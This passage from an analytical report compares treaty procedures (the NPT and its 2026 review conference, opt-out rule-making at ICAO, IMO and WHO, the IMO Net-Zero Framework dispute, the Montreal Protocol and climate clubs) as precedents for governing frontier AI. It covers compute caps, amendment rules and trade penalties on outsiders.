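Fuhrmann and Lupu's method can match countries only on what researchers can measure. A government that secretly wants a bomb hides the evidence, so two countries that look alike in the data may have different intentions. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such a hidden difference would have to be large to reverse their result. The samples are also small, so recoding a few cases can change a finding, and historians disagree about when secret programmes began. Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, found that most variables in this literature fail to explain past proliferation well and that even fewer help to predict it.

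The treaty probably reduced proliferation. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. That record is less impressive than it sounds, because North Korea did much of the preparatory work as a member. A sixfold difference probably overstates the treaty's own effect, since the American and Soviet guarantees and threats that helped bring states into it also discouraged them from building weapons.

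### The extension of 1995 and the ban treaty

Article X of the NPT required a conference after 25 years to decide, by a majority of the parties, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for fixed periods. This was the non-nuclear majority's best chance to demand progress on disarmament, since it could have granted a limited extension and made the nuclear powers seek another one later. On 11 May 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. In return, the non-nuclear states obtained a commitment to finish negotiating a test ban treaty by 1996, stronger review conferences and a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The test ban treaty is still not in force, and the Middle East zone has not been established.

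A series of fixed terms would have preserved the majority's leverage but raised periodic doubt about whether the treaty would survive. But because the decision needed only a majority, no single state could have ended the treaty by holding out. Later conferences adopted disarmament steps in 2000 and a 64-point plan in 2010, which the nuclear powers largely did not carry out.

Verdier's claim that the superpowers never delivered on their promise to negotiate disarmament is too strong, because the world's warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to 12,241 in January 2025, by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute count that Geo News (2026) cites. But the United States and Russia made most of the cuts through bilateral treaties and their own decisions, and the last of those treaties, New START, expired in February 2026.

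Frustrated non-nuclear states wrote their own treaty. In July 2017, at a UN conference that the nuclear powers boycotted, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and only the Netherlands voted against. The treaty bans possession as well as use. It needed ratification by any fifty states to enter into force, and did so in January 2021. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, the last small states to hold out over India, have all joined, but no nuclear-armed state has.

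For most of its members, the ban treaty therefore repeats a promise they made in the NPT. Rodriguez (2019), in *Will the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons affect nuclear deproliferation*, also notes that its supporters are mostly low- and middle-income countries, which were unlikely to build a bomb anyway. They hope the treaty will stigmatise nuclear weapons as the landmine ban stigmatised mines. Nuclear powers object that it distracts from the NPT and fails to address why states rely on deterrence. So far the treaty has given the majority a stronger collective voice but has not removed any warheads.

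### The review conference of May 2026

NPT members meet every five years to review the treaty and try to agree on a final document. They failed to agree in 2015, when the United States objected to the Middle East proposal, and in 2022, when Russia objected to references to Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which it occupies. They failed again on 22 May 2026.

Negotiators had already weakened the draft to save it. They removed a reference to Iran's "non-compliance" with its obligations, expressions of concern about North Korea's programme, and a call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START. They left in a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. According to diplomats quoted in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran refused,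 and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the text forward. He said that he could see there was no consensus, and that no state had blocked it.

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the conference's failure on deadlock over a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022, and concludes that review conferences should not focus on such issues. This explanation fits how all three conferences ended, but leaving a regional dispute out of the text also requires consensus, and the states involved may refuse to drop it.

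Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) gives a broader explanation. Russia alone blocked the 2022 text, whereas in 2026 several countries were prepared to obstruct, and the five nuclear-weapon states resisted serious talk of disarmament. Ankit Panda, a contributor to *What Did the NPT Review Conference Achieve?* (2026), also points to discord among Russia, the United States and China, though he considers the treaty "not broken, but bent". Viet's account partly supports them, since he called the Iran paragraph a very important reason but also mentioned difficulties in other sections. Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026) still found divisions in November over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. Settling the Iran sentence might have saved this document, but it probably would not have secured the disarmament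 programme that most members wanted.

A government also loses little at these conferences by rejecting a final document that would embarrass it, because such documents create no new legal duty and the treaty continues without them. The conference's rules allow a two-thirds vote on matters of substance once efforts at consensus have failed, though members have never adopted a final document that way. A vote could have produced a text in May, but the United States or Iran would have disowned it.

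### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the most advanced AI might need something like the IAEA, and other proposals borrow the NPT's exchange of restraint for access to peaceful technology. The most relevant part of the NPT precedent is probably the superpower collusion that Coe and Vaynman describe. The United States and China lead in AI, as the United States and the Soviet Union led in nuclear weapons, and could jointly restrain other countries while competing with each other. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that great-power rivalry is now eroding such cooperation in the nuclear field.

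The NPT's central obligation falls on states without nuclear weapons, whereas a cap on frontier AI training would mainly restrict the countries already ahead. An AI treaty that copied the NPT's division would let the leaders keep building while everyone else abstained. That might slow the spread of dangerous systems, but it would not reduce the risk of an accident in a leading laboratory.

Sharing AI is also harder than sharing nuclear technology. Inspectors can monitor a reactor while it supplies electricity, and they can weigh its fuel. An AI model can help a chemist develop either a medicine or a weapon, and anyone who obtains its parameters can copy them. Sponsors of an AI treaty could offer supervised access to a model that stays in their own data centres, but the recipients would then depend on a supplier that could cut them off, as happened to India after 1974.

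## Rules that bind unless a state objects: aviation, shipping and health

The members of the NPT have never amended it, and any nuclear-weapon state could block an amendment. Governments update the rules on aircraft, ships and disease outbreaks much more easily, because a new rule binds every member that does not object before a deadline. This procedure is called tacit acceptance or opt-out. A government that objects usually exempts only itself.

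### How the three procedures work

The Chicago Convention of 1944 founded the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, and has 193 parties. In article 37 they promise to make their rules as uniform as practicable, and they let ICAO adopt standards on subjects such as air traffic control, crew licences and accident investigation. Under article 90, each standard needs the votes of two-thirds of ICAO's Council, or 24 of the 36 states that the parties elect to it every three years. The Council places the standard in an annex to the convention and sends it to all the parties. It takes effect after three months, or later if the Council so decides, unless a majority of the parties register disapproval. No standard seems ever to have been blocked this way.

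A single state cannot block a standard but doesn't have to follow it. Under article 38, a state that finds a standard impracticable may keep its own rule if it notifies ICAO of the difference. When the Council amends an existing standard, the state has sixty days to give notice. ICAO passes the notice on to every other party.

A state that departs from a standard can face restrictions abroad, however. Other countries have to recognise its airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences only if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum. If a certificate or licence records a shortfall, the aircraft or pilot needs permission to enter another country. Countries with large markets can impose further restrictions. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration found that Mexico's aviation authority fell short of ICAO's standards, and it barred Mexican airlines from adding American routes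 until September 2023.

Objectors have more power in shipping. The *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships* (1973), known as MARPOL, keeps its technical rules in annexes. Under article 16, an amendment to an annex normally goes through these steps:

1. A party submits the proposal to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, which circulates it at least six months before a committee considers it.
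2. The committee adopts it by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting.
3. The parties then have at least ten months to object.
4. The amendment fails for everyone if one-third of the parties object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant shipping by gross tonnage.
5. Otherwise it enters into force six months later for every party except those that have declared that they do not accept it.

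There are exceptions to the rule that silence counts as acceptance. A party may declare that an amendment needs its express approval, in which case its silence counts as refusal. The committee may also decide, when it adopts an amendment, that the parties must accept it explicitly.

The World Health Organization (WHO) has the simplest procedure. Articles 21 and 22 of its constitution let the World Health Assembly, in which every member has a vote, adopt regulations on a short list of subjects that includes quarantine. A simple majority is enough, though the Assembly usually works by consensus. The regulations bind every member except those that reject them, or attach a reservation, within the period WHO sets. No matter how many members reject the regulations, they still take effect for the others.

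The table shows how many states it takes to defeat a rule before and after its adoption. The shipping figures are for Annex VI of MARPOL, which covers air pollution and has 108 parties.

| | Opposition that defeats adoption | Objections that defeat the rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation standards | 13 of 36 Council members | 97 of 193 parties |
| Shipping, Annex VI | More than one-third of the parties voting | 36 of 108 parties, or parties with half of world tonnage |
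| Health regulations | Half of the members voting | No number is enough |

### Why shipping stopped waiting for acceptances

IMO turned to tacit acceptance because explicit acceptance had failed. An amendment to its main safety treaty of the 1960s, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), took effect only once two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. IMO adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973. According to IMO's *Conventions*, none received enough acceptances. The 1966 set contained fire safety rules for passenger ships, which IMO had drawn up after a fire on the cruise ship Yarmouth Castle killed 90 people. Governments wrote all six sets into a new convention in 1974, which entered into force in 1980.

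The two-thirds rule also became harder to meet as a treaty gained members. Annex VI needed ratification by only 15 states, with half of the world's tonnage, to enter into force. An amendment that required explicit acceptance by two-thirds of its present parties would need 72 states.

Most governments that failed to accept the SOLAS amendments were probably busy rather than opposed, since IMO's members had voted for the amendments. Suppose 50 of Annex VI's 108 parties accept an amendment promptly, 10 object and 48 do nothing. Under explicit acceptance, the amendment fails because it is 22 acceptances short. Under tacit acceptance, it binds the 98 parties that didn't object, because the objectors are 26 short of the number needed to block it, provided they don't own half the world's fleet.

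IMO reports that amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months, though some are faster. In October 2016, for example, its environment committee adopted a rule requiring ships to record and report their fuel consumption. Under the IMO resolution, the rule would count as accepted on 1 September 2017 unless enough parties objected, and would enter into force on 1 March 2018. An earlier amendment, to MARPOL's annex on ships' rubbish, met no blocking objection and took effect on schedule in August 2005, according to the University of Oregon's *Amendments To the Appendix to Annex V*.

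### The health amendments of 2024

WHO's main regulations are the International Health Regulations, which require governments to detect, report and prepare for disease outbreaks. After COVID-19, governments proposed more than 300 changes. The World Health Assembly adopted a much smaller set by consensus on 1 June 2024. The amendments created a new highest level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and required each country to designate an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations.

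Negotiators weakened the text to reach consensus, before any government needed to opt out. Developing countries asked for a new fund but got a mechanism to coordinate existing money. The United States and the European Union wanted closer scrutiny of whether states comply but got a committee that can only consult and advise. Tacit acceptance removes the wait for ratifications, but it cannot reverse the concessions negotiators made to get a text adopted.

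WHO notified governments of the amendments on 19 September 2024, which gave most of them until 19 July 2025 to reject them. Eleven of the 196 parties did so, for two quite different reasons:

- Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines said that they needed parliamentary approval first. They planned to withdraw their rejections once they had it.
- Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States appear to have objected on political grounds, mainly that the regulations interfered with national sovereignty.

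Only about 2% of the parties refused on principle. The other objectors mostly ran out of time, partly because the Assembly had in 2022 shortened the period for rejecting future amendments from eighteen months to ten. The old deadline would have fallen in March 2026, and some of the seven parliaments might have finished by then. A short deadline brings a rule into force sooner, but it also forces willing governments to register as objectors if their parliaments need more time.

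The United States had started the revision by proposing a broad package of amendments in January 2022, under Joe Biden. A release from the American health department (HHS), *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), announced the rejection on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. The sovereignty objection is hard to reconcile with the text, since the amendments do not let WHO order a lockdown or a vaccination campaign, and its recommendations in an emergency remain advice. But a government that distrusts WHO may worry that the advice will be politically hard to ignore.

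The amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025 for 182 parties. Besides the eleven that had rejected them, Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia were not yet bound. These three, like the Netherlands, had rejected the shorter timetable of 2022, so they had until March 2026 to reject the new amendments, which would otherwise bind them that September. Palestine joined the regulations in December 2025. A later count in WHO's *Update from the World Health Organization* lists the amendments as in force for 184 of 197 parties. Palestine's accession accounts for only one of the two additional parties, which suggests that one of the eleven had withdrawn its rejection. Canada later withdrew its rejection too.

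The refusals on principle look more durable. The United States left WHO in January 2026, and Argentina had announced in 2025 that it would leave too, even though both countries had the right to opt out of individual rules.

A government also faces few consequences for rejecting international health rules. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many countries imposed travel restrictions that went beyond WHO's advice, and WHO could not penalise them. The remaining rejections will cause some confusion, because a "pandemic emergency" has no legal status for a state that has rejected the term. But the old regulations, including the duty to report outbreaks, still bind that state.

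### The Pandemic Agreement, which governments must opt into

WHO's members chose the opposite rule for the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty that will bind only the states that ratify it. The Assembly adopted it in May 2025, after a committee vote of 124 to 0 with 11 abstentions, and it needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. WHO's constitution requires each member to consider such a treaty within eighteen months of its adoption, but not to accept it.

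Governments can't sign the agreement until they finish an annex left open in 2025. The annex would set out how countries share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens, and how manufacturers in return make vaccines, tests and treatments available to WHO. In July 2026, about fourteen months after the agreement was adopted, WHO (2026) announced that its members had made progress but would have to keep negotiating. The health amendments were two months from binding 182 states at the same point after their adoption.

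The opt-in rule explains only part of the difference. The annex also divides valuable goods between countries, since participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their output available to WHO during a pandemic. Developing countries have reason to hold out for firm guarantees, because they have nothing left to bargain with once they have shared a virus. An opt-out rule would not have settled that dispute and might have produced many more than eleven rejections.

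### The fight over the Net-Zero Framework

In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved the Net-Zero Framework, a plan to cut greenhouse gas emissions from international shipping to net zero by about 2050. It would set two limits on the emissions from each unit of energy a ship uses, one stricter than the other, and tighten both over time. A ship that exceeded a limit would have to buy "remedial units", at a higher price if it exceeded both. The money would go into a fund, partly to help developing countries decarbonise their shipping. The committee approved the plan by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions, after the United States had left the talks.

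Approval only sent the text out for the required six months. Adoption needed a two-thirds vote, which was due at a special session in October 2025. In April, 80% of the states that voted for or against the framework had supported it, enough for adoption. But if eleven supporters had voted against it instead, support would have fallen below two-thirds.

Four days before the session opened, the American secretaries of state, energy and transportation threatened countries that supported the framework with port fees, visa restrictions on ships' crews and sanctions on officials. They also raised the possibility of barring those countries' ships from American ports. Saudi Arabia then moved to adjourn for a year. The motion needed only a simple majority and passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions.

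More states took part in that vote than are parties to Annex VI, so it doesn't show exactly how a vote on adoption would have gone. The vote also let governments avoid offending Washington without formally rejecting a climate measure. The threats probably moved some votes, but nobody can say how many, because some governments had their own doubts about the cost and how the fund would work.

The United States campaigned against the framework before adoption because blocking it afterwards would have been harder. To prevent adoption, opponents needed more than a third of the votes at a single meeting. After adoption, they would have had to persuade 36 governments, or the countries with half the world's fleet, to send IMO formal objections, and silence would have counted as acceptance. The United States also proposed requiring explicit acceptance of the framework, which would have made silence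 count as refusal again.

An individual opt-out would have done little for the United States. MARPOL requires its parties to treat ships from non-parties no more favourably than their own. A party that has declined an amendment counts as a non-party for that amendment, so its ships could still face the rules in other countries' ports. This also protects the treaty, because a shipowner gains little by re-registering in a country that has objected.

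The committee kept the framework unchanged at its next regular session, in April and May 2026. National Law Review (2026) describes an American submission from that March asking IMO to stop considering the framework. A group of mostly oil-producing states, including Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates, said that any framework should rest on consensus. MARPOL requires a two-thirds majority, so they were asking for a veto that the treaty does not give them. The committee set up a working group and let members propose new amendments.

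The working group ended in November 2026 without an agreed text. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that several delegations had begun to argue that no measure involving mandatory payments belongs in Annex VI. Article 16 requires an amendment to relate to the substance of its annex, and a new annex needs explicit acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, representing half of the world's tonnage. If the argument succeeded, the framework's supporters could lose tacit acceptance.

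IMO had reserved 4 December for resuming the special session and voting. It gave the day to the regular committee instead, so no vote took place. The committee approved a compromise outline as the likely basis for further talks, which Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) compares with the original:

| | Framework approved in April 2025 | Outline of December 2026 |
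|---|---|---|
| Emission limits | Two limits for each year, with targets to 2035 | One limit, dividing into two at an unstated date, with targets still to negotiate |
| Ships over the limit | Buy remedial units, which pay into a fund | May instead invest in projects to decarbonise shipping, possibly for profit |
| Start | In force in 2027 | In force in 2029 at the earliest, with ships complying by 2030 |

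A group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq proposed the investment option. One delegate told Carbon Brief that if shipowners choose the projects and expect a return, small island states will be the last to benefit. Tonga complained that the paper merely postponed the main disputes to the next session. Tuvalu's foreign minister, Simon Kofe, said his country was willing to continue the fight in other forums, such as the International Court of Justice.

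World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) says that most countries backed the original design and that "a handful" stood in the way. A handful of states cannot defeat a two-thirds vote, so either the opposition was larger or the supporters did not want to use their majority. Both are plausible. In 2025, 57 states voted to adjourn, and Carbon Brief doubts that even the weaker text has enough support to pass. IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, also opened the December session by asking for a measure "agreed by all". If members hold themselves to that, each has roughly the power it would have if MARPOL required consensus.

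### Which ship registries could block an amendment

Even if the IMO adopted the framework, states with enough shipping tonnage could block it by objecting. The tonnage test counts ships by the flag they fly, not by their owners' nationality. The shares below are rounded estimates for early 2025.

| Flag | Share of world gross tonnage |
|---|---|
| Liberia | 17% |
| Panama | 15% |
| China, including Hong Kong | 13% |
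| Marshall Islands | 12% |
| Singapore | 6% |
| Malta | 5% |
| Bahamas | 4% |

No three countries could block an amendment, since the largest three together have about 45%. Liberia, Panama, the Marshall Islands and China could block one, with about 57% between them. If Singapore took China's place, the total would be too close to half to call from rounded figures. With neither China nor Singapore, the three big open registries would need two smaller ones, such as Malta and the Bahamas.

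US-flagged ships make up less than 1% of world tonnage, and the Gulf states' fleets are small too. These countries could not pass this test without the big registries, which may be one reason the American threats included penalties on ships based on their flag. Washington has some influence over these registries. Private companies in Virginia run the registries of Liberia and the Marshall Islands, and the United States is responsible for the Marshall Islands' defence.

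But a blocking group of registries is unlikely. The Marshall Islands, a country of about 40,000 people on low-lying atolls, has long campaigned for a price on shipping emissions. China backs the framework. Shipowners can also change flags, so a registry that displeases them can lose some of its share of world tonnage, and with it some of its power to object.

### What an AI regime would need first

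All three opt-out procedures rest on a treaty or constitution that governments had already ratified. By ratifying it, they explicitly agreed to a procedure for making later rules, the limits on that procedure, and their own right to object. Frontier AI has no such treaty. The closest candidate, the Council of Europe's AI convention, enters into force easily but can be amended only if every party accepts. Opt-out rules could therefore help keep a cap on computing power up to date, but creating the cap would require a first agreement, with all the usual problems of ratification.

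Governments more readily let silence count as consent when the subject is technical. Most do not mind much how ships record their fuel use, so in 2016 they let specialists settle it. The Net-Zero Framework went to the same committee under the same treaty, but it put a price on fuel and moved money between countries, and it met organised resistance. In AI, a standard form for reporting incidents, a method for counting the computing power used in training, and a procedure for testing models are similar to the fuel-reporting rule. The level of a training cap is closer to the carbon price, because it determines who may build the most capable systems.

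States that reject a common standard would face few of the consequences in AI that they face in aviation and shipping. An airline needs permission to land abroad and a ship has to enter ports, so inspectors can eventually reach both. An AI developer can train a model at home and offer it abroad over the internet, or publish its parameters for anyone to download. Governments could create similar consequences by making access to their markets or to advanced chips depend on compliance with the common standard. The EU already applies its own AI rules to foreign providers that sell there. Without such consequences, the states that a new limit would restrict most could object and carry on.

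Copying MARPOL's second test would probably also give the United States a veto. If parties with half of the world's AI computing power could block an amendment to an AI treaty, the United States could do so alone, because it probably hosts well over half. It could then stop any change, including a tighter cap that every other country wanted. A test that counted objecting parties, not their computing power, would remove that veto, but the United States could still opt out, leaving most of the computing power outside the new rule. Tacit acceptance is good at overcoming inertia, but it does much less against determined opposition from a state whose participation matters.

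For a cap like the one Finke proposes, opt-out rules would still improve on his default procedure for relaxing the limit, which gives the parties five years to agree on conditions. The new organisation could propose a revised figure, a two-thirds majority could adopt it, and it would bind the parties after a year unless enough of them objected. A state that neglected the question could no longer stall the revision. However, a party that opted out of a tighter figure would keep the old one, so developers in different countries could face different caps. The treaty would have to specify whether the other parties could then suspend their own limits.

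### Is silence consent?

In ordinary contract law, a seller usually cannot bind a customer by stating that silence counts as acceptance. Critics of opt-out rules can likewise object that a government that never answered a letter from IMO has not agreed to anything.

The usual reply is that the government agreed earlier, when it joined the treaty, much as a customer does by signing a contract with an opt-out clause. The Vienna Convention allows states to consent to be bound by any means they have agreed on, which can include silence after a deadline. Abashidze's *The Mandatory Nature of International Maritime Organization Conventions* treats the procedure as a way to meet shipping's changing needs.

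This reply answers the legal objection better than the practical one. A small ministry may not have anyone who can assess a long technical amendment in ten months, so missing the deadline doesn't show what it wants. The SOLAS amendments support this, because governments also stayed silent when silence counted as refusal. Silence mostly reflects a lack of time or interest, so it is weak evidence of either consent or refusal. The case for counting it as consent is that safety rules then take effect even when governments neglect them, and a government that objects need only send a letter. That case is weaker if a powerful state threatens to retaliate, because objecting then carries a risk.

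Consent given in advance also covers less as a treaty moves away from its original subject. A government that joined Annex VI to limit sulphur and nitrogen oxides from ships' engines did not obviously agree to a global price on greenhouse gases twenty years later. The delegations that say mandatory payments fall outside the annex have an interest in defeating the framework, but it is reasonable to ask how far the original consent extends. Governments considering an AI treaty would ask the same question, with more reason, because nobody can predict what AI systems will do in twenty years.

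Opt-out deadlines can also expire before parliaments vote on new international obligations, which many countries require them to approve. The seven governments that rejected the health amendments for this reason had no good alternative under WHO's rules. Under MARPOL, each could have declared that the change needed its express approval and stayed outside until its parliament had voted, without recording an objection. An AI treaty could adopt the same clause. It could treat silence as consent for changes to reporting forms and test methods, but require explicit acceptance for changes to the level of the cap. The cap would then change more slowly, and the states with the largest data centres would have to vote for any tightening before it bound them.

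## Trade measures against outsiders: the ozone treaty and climate clubs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its parties can tighten the limits by a vote that binds all of them. A party may leave the treaty, but it has no right to opt out of a new limit, as it would in shipping or aviation. Even so, every member of the United Nations has joined, perhaps partly because the protocol restricts trade with states that stay outside. Economists call this a club, an arrangement that gives states a reason to join by reserving benefits for members or penalizing outsiders.

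### How the protocol works

The main targets were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The protocol's low threshold for entry into force let the industrialised countries start it in 1989 without waiting for poorer ones that used little. The original text, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), restricted trade with non-parties in stages:

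- Within a year, parties had to stop importing the chemicals from non-parties.
- From 1993, developing countries in the treaty could not export the chemicals to non-parties. An amendment later extended this ban to all parties.
- Parties would list products containing the chemicals and then stop importing those products from non-parties.
- Parties would consider doing the same for goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics. They later decided that this was not feasible.

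A country outside the ozone treaty could be exempt from the trade bans if it proved it was keeping to the treaty's limits. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person could delay each cut by ten years.

Parties must first try to agree on tighter limits by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide. In 1987 this majority also had to represent half of the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals, which in effect gave the rich countries a veto. Since an amendment agreed in 1990, it has instead had to include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. If 140 developing and 50 rich countries vote, a proposal needs 127 votes, including at least 71 from developing countries and 26 from rich ones. No state could block a measure alone, but 25 rich countries could block one that the other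 165 states supported.

The parties seem to have always reached consensus on these adjustments, and they moved quickly. The table shows the limits for rich countries, taken from the original text, the report of the 1990 meeting and the amended *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987).

| Meeting | Permitted CFC consumption, as a share of the 1986 level |
|---|---|
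| Montreal, 1987 | 80% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 |

Within five years, the parties changed a planned halving into a complete phase-out, and no parliament had to ratify the change. But this procedure covers only chemicals already in the treaty. To add the hydrofluorocarbons that replaced CFCs, the parties needed a formal amendment in 2016, which binds only those that ratify it.

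### What India and China obtained

By the London meeting of June 1990, the protocol's roughly 60 parties accounted for over 90% of production and consumption, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). But only 26 of about 130 developing countries had joined. India and China, which could both make their own CFCs, had not. If each had used 0.3 kilograms per person, together they would have consumed about 600,000 tonnes a year, over half of the 1986 world total for ozone-depleting substances given in Down To Earth's *The road ahead*. As outsiders, they would have had no limit on their consumption.

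In 1989 India's environment ministry and the country's CFC industry estimated that switching to substitutes would cost $2 billion. India wanted rich countries to pay the extra costs of all developing countries, on top of existing aid. It also wanted guaranteed access to the new technology and a rule on adjustments that gave poorer states equal weight. In April 1990 it hosted 17 other developing countries, including China, to agree on a common position. Reports that an Indian firm had won a contract to build a CFC plant in Iraq alarmed European negotiators, who took them as a show of strength, although the Indian negotiators had not known about the contract.

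The United States nearly prevented a deal. In May 1990 it refused to contribute new money, partly because it feared setting a precedent for climate change. It gave way in June under pressure from its allies, members of Congress and its own CFC manufacturers.

The parties created a Multilateral Fund of $160 million for three years, with another $80 million to follow when more countries joined, particularly India and China. Under UNEP's *Decision II/8*, the fund would pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", and a committee balanced between rich and developing countries would run it. Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined.

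Technology transfer was harder to settle, because private companies owned the patents and rich governments would not force them to share. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, told those governments to change their laws or patent rights if they would not sell the technology. She obtained a promise that they would take "every practicable step" to transfer it on fair terms. The amended protocol states that developing countries' capacity to comply will depend on receiving the money and technology. If a developing country reports that it cannot comply because this help has been inadequate, the other parties may not start non-compliance procedures against it before their next meeting.

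China and India announced a day apart that they would recommend joining the ozone treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990). Hansard (1991), the record of Britain's parliament, notes that China confirmed its decision in June 1991, when the parties raised the fund to $200 million. India ratified in June 1992.

India received less money than it had asked for. It had sought $1 billion for the fund, according to an opinion article in The Hindu. Some years later, Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement* put the net cost of India's programme at about $1.6 billion, of which the fund had approved some $24 million. But donors had pledged $2.7 billion to the fund by 2010, and Refindustry's *MOP 35 decides to replenish of the Multilateral Fund* (2023) reports a further $1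 billion. The new voting rule was also valuable, because it protected developing countries from adjustments they might not be able to afford. Most of these terms applied to every developing country, so when India and China held out, they also improved the treaty for those that had already joined.

### Barrett's coalition model

The economist Scott Barrett has studied why states stay out of such treaties and what trade penalties can do about it. A simple version of his coalition model has ten identical states. Each state that acts, for example by cutting its emissions, gives every state (including itself) a benefit of 1, at a cost to itself of 3.5. A state that acts alone therefore loses 2.5. If *k* states act together, each gains *k* − 3.5, and each outsider gains *k*.

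| States that act | Gain for each member | Gain for each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | No outsiders |

A coalition of four is stable. If one member leaves, the remaining three would lose by acting, so they stop, and the leaver's gain falls from 0.5 to zero. A coalition of five is not stable, because a member that leaves gains 4 from the others' efforts instead of the 1.5 it would gain by staying. The treaty therefore stays at four members, and the ten states gain 26 in total, compared with 65 under full cooperation.

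Now suppose the members penalise outsiders. A state that joins gives up 3.5 and gets back 1 from its own action, a net loss of 2.5, so any penalty above 2.5 makes joining worthwhile. With a penalty of 3, an outsider facing four members is left with 1 but would have 1.5 if it joined. Each remaining state also gains by joining, so all ten join and none is penalised.

This result assumes that penalties do not hurt the members, but trade restrictions usually hurt both sides. Suppose each member loses 0.5 for every outsider it penalises. Four members would each lose 3 by penalising six outsiders, far more than the 0.5 they gain from cooperating. A fifth state would also have to help penalise the other five, so it would join only if the penalty for staying out were above 5. With nine members and one outsider, each member loses only 0.5 and still gains 5, and a penalty above 2.5 is again enough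 to bring in the last state. Penalties that also hurt the members are therefore hard for a small group to use and much easier for a large one.

Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, found that a credible threat of sanctions may sustain full cooperation if the treaty also has a minimum participation clause. The clause spares governments from punishing outsiders almost alone. When the threat works, no state has to restrict trade, so the small number of sanctions under the Montreal Protocol is not evidence that the threat was unimportant.

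### Did trade limits bring everyone in?

Rich countries had good reasons to cut CFCs without any threat. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the United States would gain about $1.4 trillion, at a cost of about $21 billion, even if it acted alone. Most of the gain would come from avoiding deaths from skin cancer over more than a century. In the model, a country never gains by acting alone, so the model does not describe the American position. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, so the cuts were easier to monitor. DuPont, the largest, produced about a quarter and could expect to sell the substitutes.

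The ozone treaty's limits gave companies a reason to develop alternatives, so the low cost of substitutes was partly a result of the treaty and explains less of its success than it seems to. In *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, DeSombre calls the ozone case "remarkably particular", but she also points out that negotiators began without knowing how large the harm was or what action would cost.

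Money and better terms seem to have been decisive in getting India and China to join. The protocol had threatened trade limits since 1987, and its import ban took effect in January 1990, yet neither country joined until the parties had agreed on the fund, as *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer* notes. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) also attributes the treaty's success to the bargain over money and technology. But Indian officials also worried about trade restrictions if India stayed out, and the threat may have made them accept less than they would otherwise have demanded.

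The trade limits were probably most effective against countries that imported their CFCs. Since the parties made over 90% of the supply, an outsider without its own plants risked losing most of its imports. If it joined, it could keep buying CFCs for years and get help with the transition. Even for these countries the evidence is mixed, because the fund was set up at about the same time. UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* counts 17 countries that joined in the year after the London meeting, and they could have been responding to the trade limits or the fund.

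### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus wanted to apply the same logic to greenhouse gases. In *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he blames free-riding for the failure of the Kyoto Protocol. Each member of his proposed club would set a domestic carbon price at or above an agreed level, and all members would put the same tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff would be simple for customs officers to apply because it wouldn't depend on how much carbon went into each product.

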